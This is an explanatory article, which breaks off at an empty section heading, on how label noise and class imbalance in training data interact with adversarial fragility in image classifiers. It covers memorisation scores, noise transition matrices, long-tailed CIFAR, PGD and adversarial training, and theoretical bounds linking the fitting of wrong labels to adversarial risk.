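# Label Noise and Class Imbalance in Training Data as Joint Causes of Fragile Image Classifiers

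## What are label noise, class imbalance and input perturbations, and how are they measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as truck, cat or ship. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images. These collections often have two faults. The first is label noise, which means that some labels are wrong, because an annotator misread the picture or a program took the label from nearby text. The second is class imbalance, which means that some classes have far fewer pictures than others. Both faults lower a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures and can make it fragile, so that a change too small for a person to notice alters its answer.

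Separate groups of researchers have studied wrong labels, uneven classes and fragility, each with its own measures. When they wrote *Omnipotent Adversarial Training in the Wild*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) knew of only two papers on label noise and one published paper on class imbalance in training meant to resist deliberate changes to the input.

### Training, interpolation and memorisation

A network $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each class. The training set supplies $N$ images $x_i$, each with an observed label $y_i$, which is the label recorded in the dataset, right or wrong. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

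$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The usual loss $L$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the observed label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes how the loss would change with each parameter, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't check whether labels are correct, so if a picture of a truck is labelled automobile, every pass pushes the network towards answering automobile for that picture.

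Large networks can interpolate, which means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, cites an earlier experiment on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, in which networks reached over 90% training accuracy on completely random labels. No rule connects random labels to the images, so the networks must have memorized the labels case by case.

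Feldman turned this idea of storage into a definition. A network has memorised a training image's label if it gets that label right only because the image was in the training set. The memorisation score compares training with and without the image:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $S \setminus i$ is the same set without image $i$, and $h$ is a network that the training procedure $A$ produces. The probability is taken over the randomness in training, such as the initial parameter values. If 95% of networks trained with an image return its observed label, but only 10% of networks trained without it do, the score is 0.85. A typical cat image scores close to 0 because networks can learn to predict its label from the other cat images. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for counting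 a label as memorised.

Leaving out each image in turn is impractical, because a usable estimate for 50,000 images takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. For every image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and atypical images, meaning correctly labelled images that look unlike most of their class.

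A high score therefore does not prove that a label is wrong. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize much of the literature for conflating classes with few images, unusual images within a class, and labelling errors. The distinction matters in practice because an atypical image can belong to the largest class in a dataset, and a mislabelled image can look ordinary.

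### Label noise

The noise rate is the share of training images with a wrong label. It leaves out where the wrong labels go. For that, researchers use a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of true class $i$ carries the observed label $j$. The figures in this three-class example are invented:

| True class | Labelled truck | Labelled automobile | Labelled deer |
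|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Automobile | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Deer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

With 1,000 images of each class, the matrix produces 300 wrong labels among the trucks, 120 among the automobiles and 20 among the deer. That is 440 out of 3,000, a noise rate of 14.7%. In general the rate is $\sum_i \pi_i (1 - T_{ii})$, where $\pi_i$ is the share of images that truly belong to class $i$. The same matrix can therefore give a different noise rate when the class proportions change.

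The label noise described by the matrix also distorts the apparent class sizes. In the example, the true classes are equal in size, but 1,170 images are labeled automobile and only 810 are labeled truck. Label purity is the share of images with a given observed label that truly belong to that class. Only 880 of the 1,170 images labeled automobile show automobiles, so the purity of that label is 75%. In small classes, purity can fall much further than the overall noise rate suggests.

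Most experiments add noise to a clean dataset so that the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard forms. Symmetric noise at rate $\tau$ spreads the errors evenly over the other classes, so with $K$ classes each diagonal entry of $T$ is $1-\tau$ and every other entry is $\tau/(K-1)$. Asymmetric noise sends the errors to a similar class.

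The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes of equal size. *Drainage* (2025) adds asymmetric noise to it in the common way, by relabeling some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes, some deer as horses and some cats as dogs. This changes labels in only four of the ten classes, so if 40% of the labels in those four are flipped, the noise rate over the whole training set is 16%. An experiment with "40% asymmetric noise" may therefore contain fewer than half as many wrong labels as one with 40% symmetric noise.

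Human labeling errors don't match either form alone. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and majority voting cut the rate to 9.03%. The team also built a "worst" set by choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, which raised the noise rate to 40.21%. This set is a popular hard benchmark, but it overstates how often any one worker erred. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, one worker per image produced 40.20% wrong labels without any such selection.

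Wei and colleagues found that workers swapped the labels "truck" and "automobile" about 25–30% of the time, while most other errors were rare and widely scattered. The errors also depended on the individual image. People are more likely to mislabel some trucks than others, whereas a transition matrix gives every truck the same chance of a wrong label. Methods that succeed on artificial noise often did worse on human noise. Human labelling also created class imbalance. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, but the workers applied the label "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times.

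The noise rate of a dataset gathered from the web has to be estimated from a sample that people check by hand. *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset now known as Clothing1M, which contains a million product photographs from shopping sites. A program took each label from keywords in the seller's text. Its labels matched hand-corrected ones 61.54% of the time, which gives the often-quoted noise rate of 38.5%. Knitwear and sweaters were among the pairs it confused most.

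WebVision holds 2.4 million images from Google and Flickr searches for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Papers commonly give its noise rate as 20%, but the rate depends on how many annotators must accept a label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, had three annotators check each of 200 images per class. About 20% of the images got no votes for their label and 66% got two or three, so the noise rate by majority vote is about 34%. The number of acceptable images per class ranged from 24 out of 200 for "lighter" to 199 out of 200 for "tractor".

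In the newest large audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, the test data behind most published accuracy figures. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. They also found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set, so the 12% is not an estimate of the noise that ImageNet classifiers learn from, but errors in the validation labels do limit how precisely anyone can measure those classifiers' accuracy.

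### Class imbalance

The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, $\rho = \max_i n_i / \min_i n_i$. Classes with many training images are called head classes, and those with few are called tail classes. A dataset is long-tailed if it has a few large classes and many small ones. Natural collections can be very uneven. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) gives a ratio of 500 for iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 plant and animal categories, and 1.78 for ImageNet. WebVision has class imbalance as well as label noise, since its classes range from 300 images to more than 10,000, a ratio above 33.

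Cui and colleagues also made the long-tailed versions of CIFAR that most later experiments use, with ratios from 10 to 200. They deleted training images so that class sizes shrink exponentially. *Dynamic Loss For Robust Learning* (2022) writes the profile as

$$n_i = n\mu^i$$

where $n$ is the size of the largest class, $i$ is the class index and $\mu$ is a number below 1. Counting the classes from 0 to $K-1$, a ratio of $\rho$ requires $\mu = \rho^{-1/(K-1)}$. For CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, $\mu$ is about 0.6 and the ten classes keep roughly 5,000, 2,997, 1,796, 1,077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50 images.

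The long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 has about 12,400 images, a quarter of the original 50,000. Comparing it with the full dataset therefore mixes the effects of uneven classes and less data. Separating these effects requires a balanced control set of the same reduced size.

Papers define the imbalance ratio in opposite ways. Cui and colleagues divide the size of the largest class by that of the smallest. In their 2023 work on adversarial training, Li and colleagues divide the smallest by the largest, so their 0.02 is equivalent to 50 under Cui and colleagues' definition. When labels are noisy, the ratio can also depend on whether images are counted by their observed labels or their true classes.

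Imbalance in the test set affects the measurement as well. Take a test set with 900 automobiles and 100 trucks, and two classifiers:

| | Automobiles right | Trucks right | Accuracy over all images | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 855 of 900 (95%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Classifier B | 765 of 900 (85%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 84.5% | 82.5% |

Classifier A has higher accuracy over all images, where each class counts in proportion to its size. Classifier B has much higher class-balanced accuracy, which averages the per-class accuracies so that each class counts equally. Experiments on long-tailed CIFAR usually avoid this conflict by using a balanced test set, where the two measures agree. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019), for instance, reports errors on such a set.

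### Perturbations and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an image that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier misclassify it. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) give the example of a stop sign altered so that a classifier mistakes it for a speed-limit sign. An attacker without limits could replace the whole image, so each test sets a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed in a stated norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, which allows each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by up to 8.

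Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search within the budget. It uses the same gradients as training, but changes the image and leaves the parameters alone:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^t;\theta), y)\big)$$

At each step, the attack finds the direction in which the loss rises, moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and then brings the image back within the budget ($\Pi_\epsilon$) if the change exceeded it. Robust accuracy under that attack and budget is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right afterwards. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right on the unaltered images.

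An attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. PGD misses many when a defence leaves the loss flat around each image, because the gradient then gives no useful direction. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make such overestimates less likely. It runs four attacks: two variants of PGD that set their own step size, a search for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. Robust accuracy therefore tends to be lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and a comparison between papers has to use the same test.

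Common corruptions are image changes not caused by an attacker, such as blur, fog, sensor noise and compression. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies them to the ImageNet validation images at several levels of severity. Volkov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C also inherits the labeling errors in that validation set.

The main defence against deliberate attacks is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017, as a minimum over a maximum:

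$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner step searches for the change $\delta_i$ that raises the loss most within the budget, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. Longer training can lead to robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while accuracy on the training set still climbs. In 2023 experiments by Li and colleagues on clean, balanced CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training under AutoAttack peaked at 47.83% and fell to 41.90% by the end, while clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 84.44%.

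Both steps of the formula use the observed label $y_i$. If a truck is mislabelled as an automobile, the inner step moves the image away from the automobile class, possibly making it look more clearly like a truck, and the outer step still trains the network to classify it as an automobile.

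## Why does fitting wrong labels make an image classifier easier to fool?

A large network can fit the wrong labels in its training set and still classify new images well. Peter Bartlett and colleagues named this benign overfitting in a 2019 analysis of linear regression. It can happen if the network gives wrong answers only in a small region around each mislabelled training image. A new photograph of a truck rarely falls inside one of these regions, so accuracy on unaltered images hardly drops. But an attacker starts with a truck that the network classifies correctly and searches for any nearby point that it gets wrong, and the region around a mislabelled image may contain one.

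On a harder dataset, fitting wrong labels can reduce clean accuracy as well as robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that overfitting is benign for the clean accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. To explain the difference, the paper analyzes networks whose parameters do not greatly outnumber the training images.

### A guarantee for every classifier that fits the noise

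The adversarial risk of a classifier $f$ at budget $\rho$ is the probability that a random image $x$ has some point within distance $\rho$ that $f$ puts in the wrong class:

$$R_\rho(f) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\exists z:\ \|z - x\| \le \rho,\ f(z) \ne f^*(x)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of images, and $f^*(x)$ is the true class of $x$. The risk equals one minus the robust accuracy under a perfect attack.

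Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved the first lower bound on this risk from label noise. Their Theorem 1 concerns two classes and starts from $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ in the space of images. Together the balls hold at least a share $c_1$ of all images, each ball holds at least $c_2/k$ of them, and no ball contains images of both classes. Random noise then flips each training label with probability $\eta$. If the number of training images satisfies

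$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least $c_1$ at budget $2\rho$.

A given training image falls in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/k$. With $m$ images, the chance that a given ball contains no mislabelled image is at most $\delta/k$, so the chance that this happens for any of the $k$ balls is at most $\delta$. An interpolating classifier gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled image. Any other image in the same ball lies within $2\rho$ of that point, so an attacker can move it there.

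For example, suppose 1,000 separate balls hold 90% of all images in equal shares, and the noise rate is 10%. The theorem requires about 128,000 training images for a 99% guarantee. With that many, each ball contains 11 or 12 wrong labels on average, so it is very unlikely that any ball has none. Any classifier that fits every training label, whatever its architecture, would then fail on at least 90% of images under attack.

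The weak point is the assumption about the balls. Nobody has shown that MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 contains a manageable number of balls that each hold many images of one class only. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed this assumption. Their Theorem 2 lets the reader pick any bounded, closed region $C$ of image space that contains a share $\mu(C) > 0$ of the images. The covering number $N$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that cover $C$. If

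$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every interpolating classifier satisfies

$$R_\rho(f) \ge \frac{\mu(C)}{4}$$

The proof has five steps, told here with trucks and automobiles as the two classes.

1. One of the classes makes up at least half of the images in $C$. Say it is the trucks.
2. Cover the trucks in $C$ with $N$ balls of radius $\rho/2$, and discard every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of them. The discarded balls number fewer than $N$, so together they hold less than half of the trucks. The remaining balls hold at least half.
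3. With high probability, at least $\mu(C)m/4$ training images are trucks from $C$. Each of these has a chance of at least $\eta/(2N)$ of landing in a given remaining ball with a wrong label. The chance that the ball gets none is therefore at most $(1-\eta/2N)^{\mu(C)m/4}$, which the required sample size brings below $\delta/(2N)$.
4. Adding these chances over all the remaining balls gives at most $\delta/2$. So, with high probability, every remaining ball contains a truck labelled automobile, and an interpolating classifier answers automobile at that point.
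5. Two points in a ball of radius $\rho/2$ are at most $\rho$ apart. An attacker with budget $\rho$ can therefore move any truck in the ball onto the mislabelled one. These balls hold half of the trucks, and the trucks are at least half of $C$, which gives $\mu(C)/4$.

A ball may now contain both classes, because the argument uses only one of them. With more than two classes, the guaranteed risk shrinks by at most a constant factor.

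Halving the noise rate doubles the number of training images needed before the guarantee applies, but it doesn't change the guaranteed risk. Here, more training data adds wrong labels in more places and puts more correctly classified images within an attacker's reach of a mislabeled one, even though more data usually helps a classifier.

The choice of $C$ also matters, because the theorem is strongest where many images are nearly identical. Suppose 20% of all images lie in one small cube whose side equals the budget, and the rest are spread evenly over the whole space. One $L_\infty$ ball covers the small cube, so $N = 1$. At 10% noise, about 2,100 training images are then enough to guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%, in any number of dimensions.

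### What happened when researchers added wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem that let them control whether a network could fit the wrong labels. They took two MNIST images, a "0" and a "1", and made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one or the other. They flipped some of the labels, trained a network with four fully connected layers, and attacked it using 400 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 64/255.

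The conference version of *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal et al., 2021) reports results for three levels of pixel noise. At a variance of 0.1, all images of a digit were so alike that the network couldn't distinguish the mislabelled ones from the rest. It therefore failed to fit the wrong labels, and its clean and adversarial errors both stayed low. At 0.5, the network used the random pixels to identify the mislabelled images and fitted every wrong label. Its clean error rose, and its adversarial error rose more. At 0.3, when there were few wrong labels, the network didn't fit them and made no errors, even under attack. Once it began to memorise them, its adversarial error climbed quickly while its clean error stayed very low.

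This comparison is good evidence that fitting wrong labels causes the harm, because wrong labels did little harm when the network did not fit them. The positions of the adversarial examples support the same conclusion. When the team projected the network's internal representation onto two dimensions, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. The network also fitted the wrong labels late in training, so stopping early avoids some of the harm. By iteration 20 it had a good boundary and few adversarial examples, and by iteration 160 it had fitted all the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples.

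Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a chosen share of the training images in the full MNIST dataset and trained a convolutional network on them. Adversarial error rose sharply as that share grew, while clean error rose much more slowly. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with three architectures (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19). Paleka and Sanyal later read two points from the published curves for DenseNet121. Adversarial error was about 80% both with 70% label noise at a perturbation budget of 0.001 and with 10% noise at a budget of 0.004.

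On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.004 is about one step of the 255 in an ordinary image file. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about eight times larger. Attacks at 8/255 fool networks without adversarial training on almost every image, even when all the training labels are correct, so the effect of label noise is visible only at smaller budgets. Wrong labels make these networks more fragile, but correcting the labels is not enough to make them robust. Sanyal and colleagues also make this point, and they attribute some of the fragility to the features that networks learn.

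These experiments used random label errors. Human labelling errors do less damage at the same error rate. If the wrong labels are confined to rare kinds of image, a classifier can in theory fit every training label and lose almost no robustness.

### Why the theorem cannot explain the experiments

If $C$ is the whole cube of possible pixel values, its covering number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which is 784 for an MNIST image. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that at a budget of 0.2 their theorem needs about $10^{784}$ training images. A tighter count, which divides each pixel's range into five intervals of 0.2, gives $5^{784}$ balls, or about $10^{548}$. Either number of images would be impossible to collect, yet the experiments showed a strong effect with about 50,000.

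Most points in the cube are meaningless static, so a fairer calculation would count only the region that real images occupy. Suppose images vary in only $k$ independent directions. The required sample size then grows like $\rho^{-k}/\eta$. The two DenseNet121 results have the same training set size and the same error, so the theorem would imply

$$\left(\frac{0.004}{0.001}\right)^k \approx \frac{0.7}{0.1}$$

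This gives $k \approx 1.4$. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary in more than two ways, so the theorem does not describe how the network's error depends on noise and budget.

No proof can close the gap without assuming more about the data or the classifier. Paleka and Sanyal showed this with points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, where the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. They drew $1.01^d$ training points and flipped labels at any rate below 100%. With high probability, some classifier fits every label, including the flipped ones, yet its adversarial risk for any budget below 1/4 goes to zero as $d$ grows.

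This classifier gives the true class everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training points. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost always about 1.4 apart, so a new point is hardly ever within 1/4 of a mislabelled one. The points also rarely come near the class boundary. For $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, not every interpolating classifier would have to be fragile even with $1.01^d$ training points, which is about 19 trillion.

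A classifier could in principle fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and make errors only at the mislabeled points, but training does not produce such classifiers. A network's output changes gradually with its input, so fitting a wrong label also affects nearby inputs. The fragility of real networks must therefore come partly from the inductive bias of training, meaning its preference for some of the classifiers that fit the labels over others.

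### How a network spreads the damage

Paleka and Sanyal's Theorem 7 shows how much the shape of that region can matter. In the theorem, all the data lie on a line of length $W$ within a plane, as real images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The training set has on the order of $1/\eta$ points, so it contains only a few wrong labels. One family of classifiers changes its prediction only at the mislabelled points. An attacker can exploit each of these points from a distance of at most $\rho$, so the adversarial risk is proportional to $\rho$.

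The other family surrounds each mislabelled point with a region shaped like a T. Its narrow stem touches the line only at the mislabelled point, so clean accuracy does not drop. Its wide head lies above the line, less than $\rho$ away, so an attacker can push any point beneath the head upward into the wrong class. The adversarial risk of every interpolating classifier in this family stays above a constant.

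Suppose, for illustration, that the line has length 1, the budget is 0.01 and the head is 0.4 wide. One wrong label then exposes 2% of the line with the isolated error and 40% with the T. Clean accuracy is the same in both cases because no unaltered test point lies above the line.

The two authors also looked for this shape in a real network. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped. The points barely varied along the third axis. After the network had fitted all the labels, moving points by 0.04 along that axis was enough to reach a plane where it gave nearly everything the same class. The region close to the mislabelled points within the data's own plane was much smaller. This experiment is too small to establish what happens in a ResNet, but it shows that ordinary training can produce wide heads.

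They conjectured that, for some data distributions, any interpolating network with one hidden layer of $k$ units becomes fragile once the number of training points exceeds a polynomial in $k$ and $d$, divided by $\eta$. If true, this would replace the exponential requirement with one that real training sets might meet.

Sanyal and colleagues also proved that robustness can depend on which classifiers a learner considers. Their data lie in short intervals around whole numbers on a line, and the class depends on a hidden rule about the binary digits of the nearest whole number. A learner that considers only rules of this form cannot fit random wrong labels. With enough data, it finds the true rule, makes no errors on clean data, and withstands any change smaller than 1/4. A learner that may use any collection of intervals can also reach zero clean error while fitting every wrong label, by cutting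 the mislabelled points out of the intervals around them. But every such learner that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least 10%, however small the allowed change, provided the training set is large enough for a change of that size.

In this example, the noise does no harm if the learner doesn't fit it. But the designer has to know the right family of rules, and nobody knows it for photographs. Finer labels may help a network learn better features. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet50 on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100, added up its scores within each broader class, and compared it with a ResNet50 trained directly on the broader classes. The network trained on finer labels had lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget they tried, with no change to the images.

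### The same effect in regression

Regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, can be analysed more exactly. The noise in regression is a random error in each recorded value. The results don't apply directly to mislabelled images, but they separate the effect of fitting noise from other causes of fragility.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression with more coefficients than training points. Many coefficient vectors then fit the data exactly, and they analysed the shortest of these, $\hat\theta$. The standard risk $R^{\mathrm{std}}$ is its average squared prediction error, leaving out the noise in the test values. The adversarial risk $R^{\mathrm{adv}}_\alpha$ lets an attacker first move each input by up to $\alpha$ in the $L_2$ norm. The two are related by

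$$\alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2 + R^{\mathrm{std}} \;\le\; R^{\mathrm{adv}}_\alpha \;\le\; 2\big(\alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2 + R^{\mathrm{std}}\big)$$

Robustness therefore depends on the length of the coefficient vector. Hao and Zhang proved that under the conditions for benign overfitting, unless the noise is very small, standard risk goes to zero as the training set grows while adversarial risk goes to infinity. This happens even though the true relationship is robust.

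A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose each of 10,000 training points has a component of length 10 in a direction of its own, and each recorded value has an error of size 1. To fit these errors, the model needs a coefficient of 0.1 in each of the 10,000 directions. A new point has almost no component in those directions, so its prediction barely changes. But the coefficients together form a vector of length $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.1 = 10$. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 along that vector changes the prediction by 1, as much as the original error. Moving the input the same distance along only one of the 10,000 directions would change the prediction by 0.01.

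Hao and Zhang point out that without noise, the fitted vector is a projection of the true one. It cannot be longer than the true vector, so it stays robust. In this model, exact fitting is harmful only when there is noise.

The usual remedy for long coefficient vectors is ridge regression, which penalises their length. But Hao and Zhang found that, under additional conditions, any penalty strong enough to keep the adversarial risk bounded makes the standard risk worse than that of the unpenalised fit by a factor that grows without limit. The penalised model may still become accurate as data accumulate, but more slowly. They also extended the main result to very wide two-layer networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values during training, whereas the parameters of image classifiers used in practice move much further.

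Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, dropped the linear model and proved a limit for every method that fits noisy data closely. Let $n$ be the number of training points, $d$ the number of input variables, $r$ the attacker's budget and $\beta$ the smoothness of the true function. As long as $nr^d$ goes to zero, the best possible worst-case adversarial risk has the order

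$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + n r^d$$

The first term reflects how much the true function can change within the attacker's reach, and the second is the usual error of learning from $n$ points. Only the last term comes from fitting the noise, and it is proportional to the expected number of training points that the attacker can reach from a given input. Once that number is around 1 or more, the risk no longer goes to zero, and beyond that the risk grows with $n$. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The last term disappears under a looser fit, where the method may miss each training value by roughly the size of the largest errors in the data.

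Their simulations show how the loss varies with the degree of fitting. The methods below learned the curve $x^3 - x$ from 80 points whose errors had a standard deviation of about 0.7. The figures are median squared losses.

| Method | Fit to the training data | Loss without attack | Loss at budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths over the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, adjusted at training points | Within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
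| Same curve, adjusted more | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The top three rows describe the same curve except at the training points, so their losses without an attack are equal. Under attack, the closest of the three fits had about three times the loss of the smooth curve. On another curve, with an attack budget of 0.1, Peng and Yang raised the number of training points from 80 to 300. The smooth method's adversarial loss fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the singular-kernel method, which fits every point exactly, saw its loss rise from 1.233 to 2.246.

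They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its adversarial error at a budget of 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20 and ordinary error at epoch 30, so stopping when ordinary error is lowest means training slightly too long for robustness.

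With seven input variables the increase was less pronounced, as the theory predicts. The risk stops converging when the attacker's budget reaches about $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the number of input variables. For 300 cars, this threshold is 0.06 with two variables and 0.44 with seven. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, it is above 0.99, so an attacker would have to change pixels by almost their full range, whereas the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Peng and Yang's result therefore has the same limitation for images as Paleka and Sanyal's theorem. Both prove that close fitting must do harm when the data are dense compared with the budget, but they leave the fragility of image networks at tiny budgets to be explained by the inductive bias of training.

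### Does adversarial training refuse to fit wrong labels?

Adversarial training makes a wrong label harder to fit. In ordinary training, the network can fit the label by making an error at a single point, but adversarial training requires the wrong answer throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the image. If a correctly labelled truck lies within $2\epsilon$ of a truck labelled automobile, the two balls overlap, and the network cannot give both answers in the overlap. Correct labels usually outnumber wrong ones, so the network tends to fit the correct label there.

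Sanyal and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 100% training accuracy. A network trained adversarially with a budget of 0.3 failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labelled images would have received a wrong label, since one random digit in ten is right by chance, so adversarial training left only about one in eight of the wrong labels unfitted.

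The same team found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Networks trained with standard adversarial training or with TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the network's answer within the perturbation budget, did not fit any of the mislabelled examples the team shows. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the team looked for labelling errors among the images that the robust networks got wrong, and so would have missed any wrong label that the networks had fitted.

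Larger budgets leave more of the training set unfitted. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies that Sanyal and colleagues report amount to these error rates on unaltered images:

| $L_2$ budget during training | Training images wrong | Test images wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.02% | 4.75% |
| 0.25 | 2.77% | 7.23% |
| 1.0 | 13.97% | 18.38% |

The images the classifier doesn't fit include correctly labelled but atypical ones as well as mislabelled ones, which is partly why clean test accuracy also falls.

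How well adversarial training resists fitting noisy labels also depends on the method. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), Yinpeng Dong and colleagues replaced all the labels with random ones. Standard adversarial training with PGD failed to converge, but TRADES fitted the random labels. Networks therefore have enough capacity to memorise a wrong label across the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each training image, provided the balls do not overlap. Dong and colleagues argue that this kind of memorisation contributes to robust overfitting.

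### Adversarial training makes label noise of its own

Robust overfitting also appears on datasets with few wrong labels. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Chengyu Dong, Liyuan Liu and Jingbo Shang, 2021) suggests that this happens because the attack itself introduces label noise. Adversarial training changes the image but keeps the original label, which may fit the changed image less well.

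The argument uses label probabilities, so it also applies when the recorded label isn't plainly wrong. In an invented example, 80% of people would call a blurred photograph a cat and 20% would call it a dog. An attack that lowers the network's confidence in "cat" may also make the animal look less like a cat to people, leaving a 65–35 split. The network is still trained to answer "cat" with complete certainty. The mismatch between that target and the true probabilities acts like label noise, which the network begins to memorise late in training.

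A larger perturbation budget allows a larger change in an image's true label probabilities, so this label noise grows with the budget. It affects ambiguous images more than clear ones. Dong, Liu and Shang use these effects to explain why robust overfitting depends on both the budget and the quality of the data. Their method for recalibrating the labels of altered images reduced robust overfitting, which supports their account, though softer labels might also help by discouraging overconfidence.

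When a dataset already contains labelling errors, adversarial training makes some of the wrong labels harder to fit, but it also perturbs correctly labelled images so that their labels match them less well. A larger perturbation budget strengthens both effects.

### When wrong labels act as a regulariser

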